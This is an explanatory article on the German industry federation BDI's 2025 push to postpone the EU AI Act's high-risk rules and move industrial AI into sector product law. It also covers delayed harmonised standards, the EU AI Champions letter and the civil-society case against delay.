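# BDI's 2025 call to postpone and simplify the EU AI Act

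## BDI, the AI Act and the EU's turn towards simplification

In July 2025 the Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked the European Commission to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI by at least 24 months, and to move AI built into industrial products out of the Act and into product law. The EU partly granted the request. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules by 16 months for a list of sensitive uses and by 12 months for regulated products, and moved one product group, machinery, into product law.

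### BDI and its position in 2023

BDI's members are trade associations that each represent a whole industrial or service sector. Its *Members* page gives their number as 38, and individual companies cannot join. Among the best known are the associations of the car makers (VDA), the machine builders (VDMA), the electrical and digital industry (ZVEI) and the chemical industry (VCI). According to BDI, German industry comprises more than 100,000 companies, employs over eight million people and accounts for just under a quarter of the country's gross domestic product. Most of the sectors BDI represents make physical goods, which helps to explain why product law is so prominent in its view of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence).

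The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. By September 2023 there were three versions, one each from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. BDI's *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023) compares them article by article and names the version BDI preferred. It considers only options that one of the three institutions had already raised, so it does not describe the law that BDI would have written.

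BDI welcomed the principle of regulating AI according to risk but objected to where the lines between risk levels were drawn and how much work each duty would create. It wanted AI in regulated products to count as high-risk only if the AI directly influences the safety features that make an outside check of the product necessary. It argued that AI in tightly regulated industries such as medical devices and aviation should be covered by those industries' own laws, an early form of the demand it made in 2025. It rejected the Parliament's plan to make professional users of high-risk AI assess the effects on fundamental rights, arguing that the developer's risk management would already cover them. It also warned that a strict duty of human oversight could effectively ban some highly automated uses, where processes run too fast for a person to follow or where intervening would be dangerous.

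BDI called 36 months "the absolute minimum" for companies and supervisory authorities to prepare. The final law allowed 36 months for AI in regulated products and 24 months for the other high-risk uses. BDI had more success over who decides whether a listed system is harmless. The Parliament had wanted providers (the parties that develop AI systems and put them on the market) to notify a regulator if they thought so and wait for its confirmation. Under the final law, providers make that assessment themselves, document it and register the system.

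### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The next tier is high-risk AI systems, which a provider may sell only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Lighter transparency duties apply to AI such as chatbots and deepfakes, and most remaining AI carries few duties or none. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter because a single model can be used for both harmless and risky purposes.

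An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A listed system can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

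The other route runs through Annex I, a list of EU product laws, and requires two conditions. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product that one of these laws covers, or must itself be such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stresses that only a subset of the AI in regulated products meets both conditions.

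Much depends on the meaning of "safety component", for which the Act offers two alternative tests. An AI system passes the first if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, like a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its cell. It passes the second if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The Commission's draft illustrates the second test with household gas appliances. Software that tunes combustion to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that plans heating times is not, since a fault would only leave the household with a cold room or a higher bill. By the same reasoning, much industrial AI falls outside the high-risk class, including systems that improve a machine's efficiency or check non-safety aspects of quality, provided a fault would endanger nobody.

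If a product's AI is high-risk, how the Act applies to its maker depends on whether the law governing the product is listed in Section A or Section B of *Annex I*. Section A originally listed twelve laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product rules. They cover machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, among other products. Section B listed eight laws, covering cars, motorcycles, tractors, marine equipment, railways and aviation.

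Lifts and cars illustrate the difference between Section A and Section B. The European Commission cites AI that times a lift's doors as an example of a safety component, because a malfunction could injure a passenger. Lifts belong to Section A, so the AI Act's requirements apply directly and in full, alongside existing lift law. The Commission also counts AI lane assistance as a safety component, because it could steer a car into a collision. But cars belong to Section B, where nearly all of the Act's provisions do not apply. The main remaining provision requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules under the vehicle approval regulation. Car makers therefore have no high-risk duties under the Act itself, and such duties will apply only through vehicle law once the Commission has adopted those rules.

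The later dispute about industrial AI is largely about these two mechanisms. Direct application fixes what the duties are and when they begin. An instruction to take requirements into account lets the Commission adapt them to a sector's existing tests and approvals, and Section B set no deadline for doing so. This arrangement gives manufacturers a single rulebook, but the people who use their products may wait longer for AI-specific safeguards.

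### How companies show that they comply

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, it requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy but specifies no test procedure or pass mark. This is normal in EU product law. As the European Ombudsman explains, such legislation has since 1985 set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

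Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards for the AI Act through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission has asked them to cover ten areas, including risk management, data governance, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity" for the requirements the standard covers, which no other technical document can provide. An authority that doubts the company's system then has to prove that it falls short.

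The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. For Section A products, it follows the procedure already set by the product law, with the AI requirements added. If that procedure requires an outside check, a notified body performs it. Notified bodies are organisations, often private testing companies, that a member state has designated for the task. A body that already certifies medical devices may also assess the AI in them, but only if the designating authority has confirmed that it meets several of the AI Act's own criteria for notified bodies.

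Standards are voluntary, so providers can comply with the Act without them. When one is missing, though, there is no agreed way to show compliance, so a provider must work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or sufficient oversight means for its system, and defend its reading to a notified body or regulator that may disagree. An international standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, already exists, but the Commission considers that its aims and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, and has ordered a new standard.

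The lack of harmonised standards also changes the procedure in two situations, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Providers of biometric systems may choose to assess their own systems if they apply harmonised standards, but must otherwise use a notified body. Some Section A laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied every relevant standard for its product. Under the AI Act, it keeps that option only if it has also applied standards covering all the AI requirements. A manufacturer that used to certify its own product could therefore have to wait for a notified body solely because the AI standards were late. The Commission can preserve the option in both situations by writing "common specifications" to substitute for the missing standards. For recruitment or credit-scoring software, the procedure is the same with or without standards, so in this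 respect delay affects some BDI members more than sellers of such software.

### The original timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its obligations were to begin later. BIPT's *Application of the AI Act*, a guide from the Belgian telecoms regulator, sets out the original steps:

| Original date | What was to begin |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; staff training in AI ("AI literacy") |
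| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models; rules on notified bodies, national authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses; transparency duties; most other provisions |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |

Legislators scheduled the rules on notified bodies a year before the high-risk duties so that supervision and certification would be running when those duties began. They did not make the start of the duties depend on the standards being ready. The dates were fixed, so if the standards came late, as they did, the duties would start without them.

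The Act also exempted high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 from the rules unless their design changed significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. The first costs would therefore have come mainly from new and redesigned systems.

### Draghi, simplification and "stop the clock"

In September 2024, less than six weeks after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, presented a report on the future of European competitiveness to the Commission. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states, and argued that inconsistent and restrictive rules hold back innovative companies that want to grow in Europe. He cited the AI Act as an example of a law that tries to avert risks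 in advance, and pointed out that some leading models had already passed the computing-power threshold at which its additional duties for GPAI models begin. He recommended simpler and more uniform regulation, but did not call for a pause to part of the AI Act until a year later.

BDI opened its July 2025 paper, *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, with a reference to the Draghi report and a list of nine digital laws that, it said, together tie up money and staff that companies could spend on research. BDI took its diagnosis that Europe's competitiveness is under severe pressure from that report, but had to make its own case against the AI Act's product rules. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), however, in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, credit several of the laws on BDI's list with protecting people against online harms and markets against anti-competitive conduct.

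Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had pledged to "cut red tape" (Pinsent Masons, 2025). In early 2025, the Commission set a target of reducing companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies. Its main tool was the omnibus, a legislative package that amends several existing laws at once.

The first omnibus, of February 2025, concerned sustainability laws, including one that requires companies to publish data on their environmental and social effects and another that requires large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains. The Commission made two proposals, one to rewrite these duties and a much shorter one to postpone them in the meantime. Parliament and Council passed the shorter one in April 2025, less than two months after the Commission had proposed it. It postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet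 begun, and the first supply-chain duties by one year. The argument for the "stop-the-clock" directive, as it became known in Brussels, was that companies should not spend money preparing for obligations that the EU was about to change.

It also offered a precedent for postponing duties that legislators had already adopted. Pinsent Masons reported in summer 2025 that proposals drafted by the Polish government raised the possibility of doing the same for completed digital laws, including the AI Act's enforcement provisions. In June the Commission had opened a consultation on the Act's high-risk rules, in which it indicated that it was considering changes to the classification of AI systems and to the duties of those who develop, sell or use them. BDI's paper, dated 15 July, three days before the consultation was to close, suggested a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for digital laws whose standards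 were not ready.

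## What BDI asked for in July 2025 and why

BDI addressed *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (2025) to the European Commission. On 15 July 2025 it also sent the paper to members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, and to the federal ministries for the interior, digital affairs and the economy, according to its entry in the German lobby register, *Digitalregulierung der EU innovationsfreundlicher ausgestalten (Digital Simplification Package)* (2025). The register covers only lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so it doesn't show whom BDI approached in Brussels. The German recipients mattered because the federal government votes in the Council, which must approve any change to the AI Act.

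Most of the paper's 28 pages concern cybersecurity, data and telecoms law. The AI Act takes up about four of them.

### More time

For digital laws in general, BDI asked the Commission to "postpone or ease the implementation until 36 months after standards are available". For the AI Act, it asked for a fixed extension of 24 months ("at least" 24 months in the paper's summary) for both Annex III uses and Annex I products. This would have moved the dates to August 2028 for Annex III and August 2029 for Annex I, though BDI did not state them. It also wanted to link the Act's transition periods to the availability of standards, but did not say how this would combine with the 24 months.

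The 36-month rule and the 24-month extension can produce quite different dates. Suppose that in December 2026 the standards bodies finish the standard a provider needs. Another submission in the lobby register, *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, said key standards were unlikely to be ready before then.

| Rule | Start for Annex III uses | Start for Annex I products |
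|---|---|---|
| Original timetable | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| 24-month extension | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| 36 months after the standard | December 2029 | December 2029 |

The extension alone would give a seller of recruitment software 20 months to work with the finished standard, and a maker of Annex I products 32 months. The 36-month rule would add 16 months for the software seller but only four for the product maker.

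If the standard came later than December 2026, the date under the 36-month rule would also be later, but the date under the extension would not change. The date under the rule also depends on when the 36 months begin. In its proposals on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products, BDI counted them from a standard's publication in the Official Journal, which follows the Commission's review. If that review took six months, the duties in the example would begin in June 2030. A moving date would protect companies from having to comply without standards, but it would not give them a fixed day to plan for. It would also give the industry experts who help to write the standards some influence over when their own companies' duties begin.

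ZVEI, BDI's member association for the electrical and digital industry, asked for less time than BDI. In *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* (2025), dated six days after BDI's paper, it called 24 months from the publication of standards realistic. In the example, if publication followed at once, the duties would begin in December 2028.

BDI also asked for a 24-month delay, to August 2027, for the duties on general-purpose AI models. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025), 18 days after BDI's paper. The EU could not have amended the Act in that time, since even its unusually quick postponement of the sustainability rules had taken almost two months. To grant the request, legislators would have had to suspend duties that already applied.

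BDI's case for delay began with the standards, which were well behind schedule. A company that develops a high-risk system without them faces legal uncertainty and may have to redesign the system once they appear. BDI expected many companies to put off investing in such systems rather than take that risk. It added that member states were slow to set up their authorities, and that basic questions remained open, such as what counts as high-risk and how much a system can change before it needs a new assessment. BDI also thought European companies would fall behind while they waited for answers, because the United States was reducing its regulatory hurdles.

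BDI gave no figures for the investment at stake, and the figures ZVEI published only partly support BDI's argument. In ZVEI's industry, 65% of companies did not yet know how they would implement the Act's requirements, and 85% said the Act in its current form did not make them more competitive. But the main obstacles to AI that ZVEI listed were unclear economic benefits, missing data or fear of data misuse, and a shortage of skilled staff. It mentioned regulation separately, as one reason failed AI projects are expensive in Germany. More time would help the companies that did not know how to comply, but these figures give little reason to expect that more time alone would release much investment.

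### Two proposals for industrial AI

BDI's main aim for the content of the Act was to move industrial AI into the laws for each product sector, and its paper proposes two different ways to do this. BDI uses "industrial AI" to mean AI used in manufacturing or built into products such as machines and medical devices.

In the summary and the introduction to the AI chapter, BDI asked the Commission to exclude Annex I products from the Act altogether. Sector laws would then contain rules on AI only "if there is a need for regulation". For example, the Act would no longer classify AI that times a lift's doors as high-risk, and legislators could decide that existing lift law was enough.

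Later in the paper, BDI proposed merging the two sections of Annex I and extending "the more flexible Section B approach" to all of it. The Act would then treat lift makers as it already treats car makers. It would still classify the door system as high-risk, but its requirements would apply to the maker only through lift law.

The clause for tractors, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER XIII*, works like the one for cars. It covers the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, such as risk management, suitable training data and human oversight, but does not mention the separate part of the Act on the duties of providers and deployers (professional users of AI systems).

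The original Act inserted a clause of this kind into each of the eight Section B laws. Merging the two lists would therefore not bring AI requirements into lift or toy law unless legislators also added such a clause to each law they moved and made sure that it empowered the Commission to adopt suitable detailed rules.

BDI may have seen the merger as the practical way to achieve the exclusion, since under both proposals the Act's requirements would no longer apply directly to manufacturers. But the two could affect the public very differently. AI-specific rules for lifts might never follow an exclusion, whereas after a merger the Commission would have to consider them whenever it next adopted detailed rules on the subject.

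BDI's complaint about cars also raises doubts about the merger. Cars already belong to Section B, yet BDI wrote that the industry faced "a particularly pressing risk of double regulation". It argued that EU vehicle approval law and the technical rules of the UNECE, a United Nations commission that sets international vehicle standards, already cover every relevant aspect of AI in driver assistance and autonomous driving. In its view, adding the AI Act's requirements would create more audits and paperwork without meaningfully improving safety, and would put EU rules at odds with the UNECE's. If BDI is right, Section B only postpones double regulation until the Commission writes the sector rules. Exclusion would solve this problem, but the merger would put the other industries in the same position as car makers.

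To contain this risk, BDI wanted legislators to declare the Act a "maximum harmonisation instrument", so that detailed sector rules could not require more of an AI system than the Act does. One aim was to let companies in different sectors use the same AI standards. BDI also worried that sector regulators would widen the high-risk class. In discussions about radio equipment and toys, it saw attempts to treat AI-based cybersecurity functions as safety components, and to require outside checks where the law lets manufacturers assess their own products.

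The ceiling would prevent such additions, but also some that might be justified. For example, a regulator that discovered a danger specific to surgical robots could not respond with AI requirements stricter than the general ones. BDI did not ask for a matching minimum. Under the Section B approach, the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account, so sector rules could be weaker than those requirements but not stricter.

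### A robot under two laws

An example of what BDI means by double regulation would be a robot that works next to people without a safety fence and uses cameras and machine learning to detect a person and stop its arm.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies to the robot from January 2027. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety and health agency, says the regulation is partly meant to cover machines in which learning AI performs safety functions. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body, called a notified body, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If the robot's detection system is of this kind, it needs that assessment. As a safety component that needs an outside check, it would also have met both of the original AI Act's conditions for a high-risk system.

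Under the original timetable, the AI Act's requirements would have followed in August 2027. The maker would have had to show, among other things, that the training images sufficiently represented the people and surroundings the robot would encounter, that the system logged relevant events, and that a person could oversee it effectively. If the robot had gone on sale in January, the maker would have needed another assessment by August to keep selling it, because the Act exempted only systems on the market before August 2026.

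The Act limits some of the duplication. Under the original text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), makers of Section A products may build the AI tests and reports into procedures that product law already requires, and they draw up a single set of technical documentation for both laws. The robot's maker would still have to meet two sets of requirements, with two sets of standards that might conflict, and find a notified body qualified to assess both.

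BDI's argument is strongest on the notified bodies. BDI said they are "neither clearly authorised nor equipped" to handle the AI requirements under existing product laws, and they are already under strain in sectors such as medical devices. If too few bodies qualify, a finished product has to wait for assessment, even if its maker has combined the paperwork well. BDI expected the burden to fall most heavily on cars, machinery and medical equipment, where European manufacturers have long been strong. In a press release that mentions manufacturing robots, it called for "clear guardrails instead of a second layer of scrutiny".

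Research from outside the industry associations supports part of this account. Between November 2024 and December 2025, Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for production technology, worked with 15 companies on AI applications in areas such as manufacturing and humanoid robotics. A law firm classified each application under the AI Act, and the institute reviewed its technical documentation. Fraunhofer IPA's *KI rechtssicher in die Praxis bringen* (2026) reports that companies were often unsure how to deal with several laws at once and feared unnecessary work. It adds that more AI systems need an outside check because harmonised standards are lacking. However, the project did not measure what the overlap between laws costs. It also found that many companies knew too little about the coming rules, which a later deadline would not in itself change.

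Fraunhofer IPA also notes that many experts want a clearer definition of "self-evolving" in the Machinery Regulation. The definition could decide how the law treats the robot. If a detection system that stops learning before it leaves the factory does not count as self-evolving, it may not need an outside check, and without that check it would not be high-risk under the AI Act either.

BDI also claimed that Annex I products "present some of the lowest fundamental rights risks" of all the systems the Act covers, yet face some of its most extensive obligations. The robot, for example, needs an outside check even though it does not decide who gets a job or a loan, while the provider of recruitment software can assess its own product.

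But the Act's purpose is to protect health and safety as well as fundamental rights, and a robot that fails to detect a person can kill them. BDI's claim also fits some Annex I products better than others. A diagnostic device trained mainly on data from one group of patients may work less well for others, which raises a question of discrimination as well as safety. BDI did not compare the risks of different Annex I products.

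### Other demands and BDI's limit

BDI wanted to exempt AI that companies in the same corporate group supply to one another. The Act covers systems that a company develops for its own use as well as those it sells, and BDI considered this an unnecessary burden because most of the safeguards address risks to consumers and the public. BDI would have kept rules that protect employees, such as the banned practices and the requirements for AI in recruitment and performance evaluation. The effect of the exemption would depend on how broadly legislators interpreted this category of employee protections. For example, if one company in a car group builds the detection system for a robot in a sister company's plant, a fault endangers the workers there as much as if the plant had bought the system from an outside supplier. BDI did not say whether the exemption would cover such a case.

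BDI also found the technical documentation for high-risk systems too extensive and asked for simpler requirements and templates. The original Act already promised a simplified form for small and medium-sized companies, but BDI wanted relief for all providers.

BDI criticised the thresholds at which the Act assumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" and imposes additional duties. It considered measures such as computing power and the number of users arbitrary, and wanted criteria based on actual risks that other laws do not address, though it did not propose any. Its members have a more direct interest in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a company's own purposes. BDI asked for clear criteria for exempting fine-tuned models, to prevent responsibilities from shifting inappropriately from the original developer to the company that adapts the model.

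BDI also asked legislators to make the Act's transparency and data rules consistent with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It wanted clarity on how data protection authorities would interpret cases that also involve the AI Act, such as the use of AI in personnel management.

BDI demanded an immediate end to work on the AI Liability Directive when the proposal's withdrawal was already nearly certain. The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022. It was meant to strengthen the procedural position of people who sue for damages outside a contract (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). BDI argued that the directive would overlap with existing law, including the Product Liability Directive, and burden companies without real benefit. But the Commission had already listed the proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025 because it foresaw no agreement (EAPIL, *European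 Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). It approved the withdrawal on 16 July (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025), the day after BDI's paper, so BDI's request can hardly have caused the decision.

BDI set a general limit on simplification, writing that the EU must not achieve it by "reducing the rights of natural persons" and should cut only irrelevant rules that do not affect the transparency of AI systems. Documentation templates and a consistent reading of overlapping laws would probably stay within this limit, but the delay for Annex III is harder to reconcile with it. Job applicants, borrowers and people under police investigation would have to wait two more years for the Act's safeguards, although data protection and anti-discrimination law would continue to apply. BDI could answer that a postponement leaves the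 safeguards intact, but it did not discuss how the wait would affect these people.

### Why BDI wanted Germany to move quickly

In September 2025, Germany's digital ministry published a draft law to implement the AI Act and name the authorities that would supervise it. On 10 October, three months after asking the EU for more time, BDI called for the law to be passed quickly so that companies would have legal certainty. In the same statement, BDI's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689* (2025), it again asked the EU to simplify the Act for Annex I products. BDI also called for swift implementation in the title of its register entry, BDI's *Zügige Umsetzung des Durchführungsgesetzes der KI-Verordnung vorantreiben* (2025).

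These requests are compatible because the German law sets up institutions, while the duties on companies come from the AI Act itself. The Act's rules on national authorities had taken effect in August 2025, so Germany was already behind schedule. Without these authorities, companies have no official contact for questions about their systems, and nobody can designate the notified bodies that the robot's maker needs. BDI wanted the institutions to be ready before the duties began. Its July paper had cited the slow creation of national authorities as one reason for delay, so faster progress in Germany would have weakened that argument, but it would not have supplied the missing standards.

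BDI's preference for sector law extended to supervision. It accepted the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, as the interim central authority, but wanted a new digital regulator to take over later. It wanted existing product authorities, including the Federal Motor Transport Authority for cars, to remain responsible for Annex I products. For uses that affect fundamental rights, BDI preferred supervision by an independent chamber at the Network Agency rather than by the data protection authorities, which it said had no experience of product regulation and had not proved friendly to innovation.

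BDI also criticised the authorities' power to overrule a maker's assessment and classify its system as high-risk, because it feared that this would make it even harder to distinguish high-risk systems from others. Without that power, however, a maker that wrongly judged its system harmless could keep it outside the high-risk rules.

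## Other calls for delay and the case for keeping the timetable

BDI joined an existing campaign to delay the AI Act. On 3 July 2025, twelve days before BDI sent its paper to politicians in Berlin, executives of several dozen European companies asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three other commissioners for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act.

### The EU AI Champions letter

The executives wrote as part of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies that formed in February 2025 to promote AI in European industry. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the group and organised the letter, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

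Reports differ on how many signed. CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025), citing the Financial Times, gives 44 company heads. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* gives 46 signatories, and Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* gives 49. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* has 50 names: 46 companies, three associations and the initiative itself. heise online therefore probably counted only companies, and 49 would fit if Quinn left out the initiative. The 44 may come from an earlier version of the list, which kept growing and now has 58 names on the initiative's website.

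Large German signatories include Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, Siemens Energy, Südzucker and United Internet. BDI, Siemens and SAP did not sign, although SAP belongs to the initiative. Kroet and Genovese name Siemens as a signatory in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, apparently confusing Siemens with Siemens Energy, a separate company.

The signatories wanted a pause about as long as the one BDI sought, and they also wanted it to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued, much as BDI did, that guidelines and standards were unfinished and that the EU needed time to simplify the rules. But they proposed no specific changes to the Act and did not mention product law, which mattered less to many of them than to BDI's members. The signatories include banks, retailers and software companies, while Airbus and Mercedes-Benz make products in Section B, where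 the high-risk duties did not apply directly. Philips, which makes medical devices, is an exception.

One of their complaints was that duties for general-purpose models would begin in August while the code of practice meant to help companies meet them was still missing. The final code came out later in July (King & Spalding, 2025), which weakened this complaint considerably.

Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) describes a separate letter in which dozens of start-ups and investors, including the AI companies Synthesia and Lovable, warned that start-ups could leave Europe.

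### Siemens, SAP, Draghi and the governments

Shortly after the Champions letter, the heads of Siemens and SAP told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that they wanted the EU to revise its rules, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. Roland Busch of Siemens had refused to sign a letter asking for delay because he thought it did not go far enough. Techzine links that letter to Google and Meta, neither of which signed the Champions letter, so it may have been a different letter.

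Busch complained mainly about data. He said European companies had a "treasure trove of data" that they could not yet use, and he called the Data Act, another EU law, "toxic" for digital business models. SAP's Christian Klein warned against simply copying the American approach and said a lack of infrastructure was not Europe's main problem. Pausing the AI Act would not have changed the Data Act, which may be why Busch considered a pause too little. BDI's paper, most of which deals with other digital laws, is closer to his position than the Champions letter is.

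In September 2025 Mario Draghi also called for a pause, though a narrower one than BDI's. According to Kroet and Genovese, he told a conference that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. He therefore wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". Unlike BDI's proposal, his would not have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, but he set no end date. His condition would also be hard to meet, because much of the evidence about the drawbacks would come from applying the rules. Trials with volunteer companies could supply only some of that evidence.

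Some governments had signalled that they were open to a delay before the companies wrote. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) reports that in early June Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said Germany was "very open" to reviewing an extension of the deadlines because companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. When BDI asked the German government for a delay, the government was already leaning towards one.

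Denmark, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2025, supported a pause more firmly. In October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued that there was no point in imposing duties before companies had the guidelines and standards to meet them. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she told Agence Europe. Stieffatre's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as other supporters.

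### The Commission's refusal and the case against delay

The Commission turned the companies down within a day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Reuters on 4 July. According to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*, the Commission insisted that the deadlines were legally binding. The deadlines were binding, but the Commission could propose changing them, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had kept that option open. RCR Wireless reported that she would decide by the end of August whether to pause the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready. In October, Stieffatre still saw little sign that the Commission wanted to reopen the issue, but the Commission proposed a postponement the following month.

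In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), sent to the Commission on 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts opposed any delay or reopening of the Act. The signatories include the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC, the European Disability Forum and a federation of public service unions. They were responding to the wider simplification drive, and BDI's paper is dated six days later, so the letter does not address BDI's specific proposals.

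Their central argument was that there was no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work. They wanted any proposal to follow a full impact assessment and a public consultation. They welcomed efforts to make digital laws more coherent, but doubted that changes would stay small once legislators reopened the Act. They pointed to the first omnibus, which in their view had gone far beyond its stated aims and greatly weakened the sustainability laws. The European Ombudsman was already investigating how the Commission had prepared that omnibus.

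The signatories also argued that companies dominated the standards work and were mainly responsible for its delay. They therefore called it "especially regrettable" that companies now used the delay as a reason to stop the clock.

The signatories saw a postponement as part of a wider loss of protection. The Commission was abandoning the AI Liability Directive, which they had expected to help people harmed by AI. It had also not set up the Advisory Forum, through which civil society was supposed to take part in implementing the Act. They asked the Commission to create the forum and concentrate on enforcement. They described consumer protection and fundamental rights as Europe's "real competitive advantage", while BDI and the Champions treated the rules as a competitive handicap.

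Another argument against delay came from a round table of NGOs, regulators and several member states on 22 September 2025. In its report on the meeting, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the July letter, described a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause can lead member states to put off naming their supervisory authorities. The missing authorities then become a reason for a pause, as they did in BDI's July paper.

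The circle is plausible, and Kroet and Genovese reported that same month that most member states had not made clear who would supervise companies. But this does not show that talk of a pause caused the delay, since governments can be late for many other reasons. Some states at the round table wanted to suspend the high-risk duties, but only for a "limited and targeted" period. BDI's proposal to start the duties 36 months after the standards, whenever those arrived, would not clearly have met that condition.

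### Can companies comply without finished standards?

Advocates of delay were right that the standards would be late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and the expected delivery date changed several times.

| Date of announcement | Expected delivery |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | April 2025 (Commission deadline) |
| April 2025 | 2026 (standards bodies' forecast) |
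| June 2025 | August 2026 (new Commission deadline) |
| September 2025 | First standards in the second half of 2026 (standards committee's forecast) |
| October 2025 | Key standards by the last quarter of 2026 (standards bodies' target) |

Most of these dates come from the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation that the standards committee JTC 21 gave to national officials. Euronews (2025) reported the April 2025 forecast. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the second deadline as August 2025, but August 2026 is more plausible, because an extension agreed in June 2025 would otherwise have lasted only two months. The standards bodies missed the deadline in either case.

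Even if the standards had been delivered on time in August 2026, they would have come too late for the original timetable. The Annex III duties were to begin that month, and the Commission would still have had to review the standards before companies could rely on them.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up work on the standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the final vote if its public consultation went well, with any remaining comments left for the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to adapt to a revised standard soon after adopting the first.

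The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents the development and maintenance of its systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records its adoption on 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal on 14 October. The standard gave companies a presumption of conformity only once it was cited.

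The European Parliament's research service reported that the other standards were still in development as of 21 October 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. Under the original timetable, a provider of recruitment software would have had to comply from 2 August 2026 with no standard it could rely on for legal protection.

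Companies can still comply without standards, but some manufacturers would then no longer be allowed to assess their own products. ZVEI's *Verschlankung des AI Acts*, a position paper of June 2025, warns that this could cause a sudden rush of requests to notified bodies. ZVEI proposed that, if the EU kept its dates, manufacturers be allowed to assess their own products until the standards were available.

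That would have removed the bottleneck without postponing the duties, but it would have left manufacturers to judge their own safety systems while the criteria were still vague. In 2025 the Commission also had other options besides keeping the timetable unchanged or suspending the duties for two years. These included common specifications to replace missing standards, and Regnier told Euronews in April 2025 that the Commission might consider temporary guidance.

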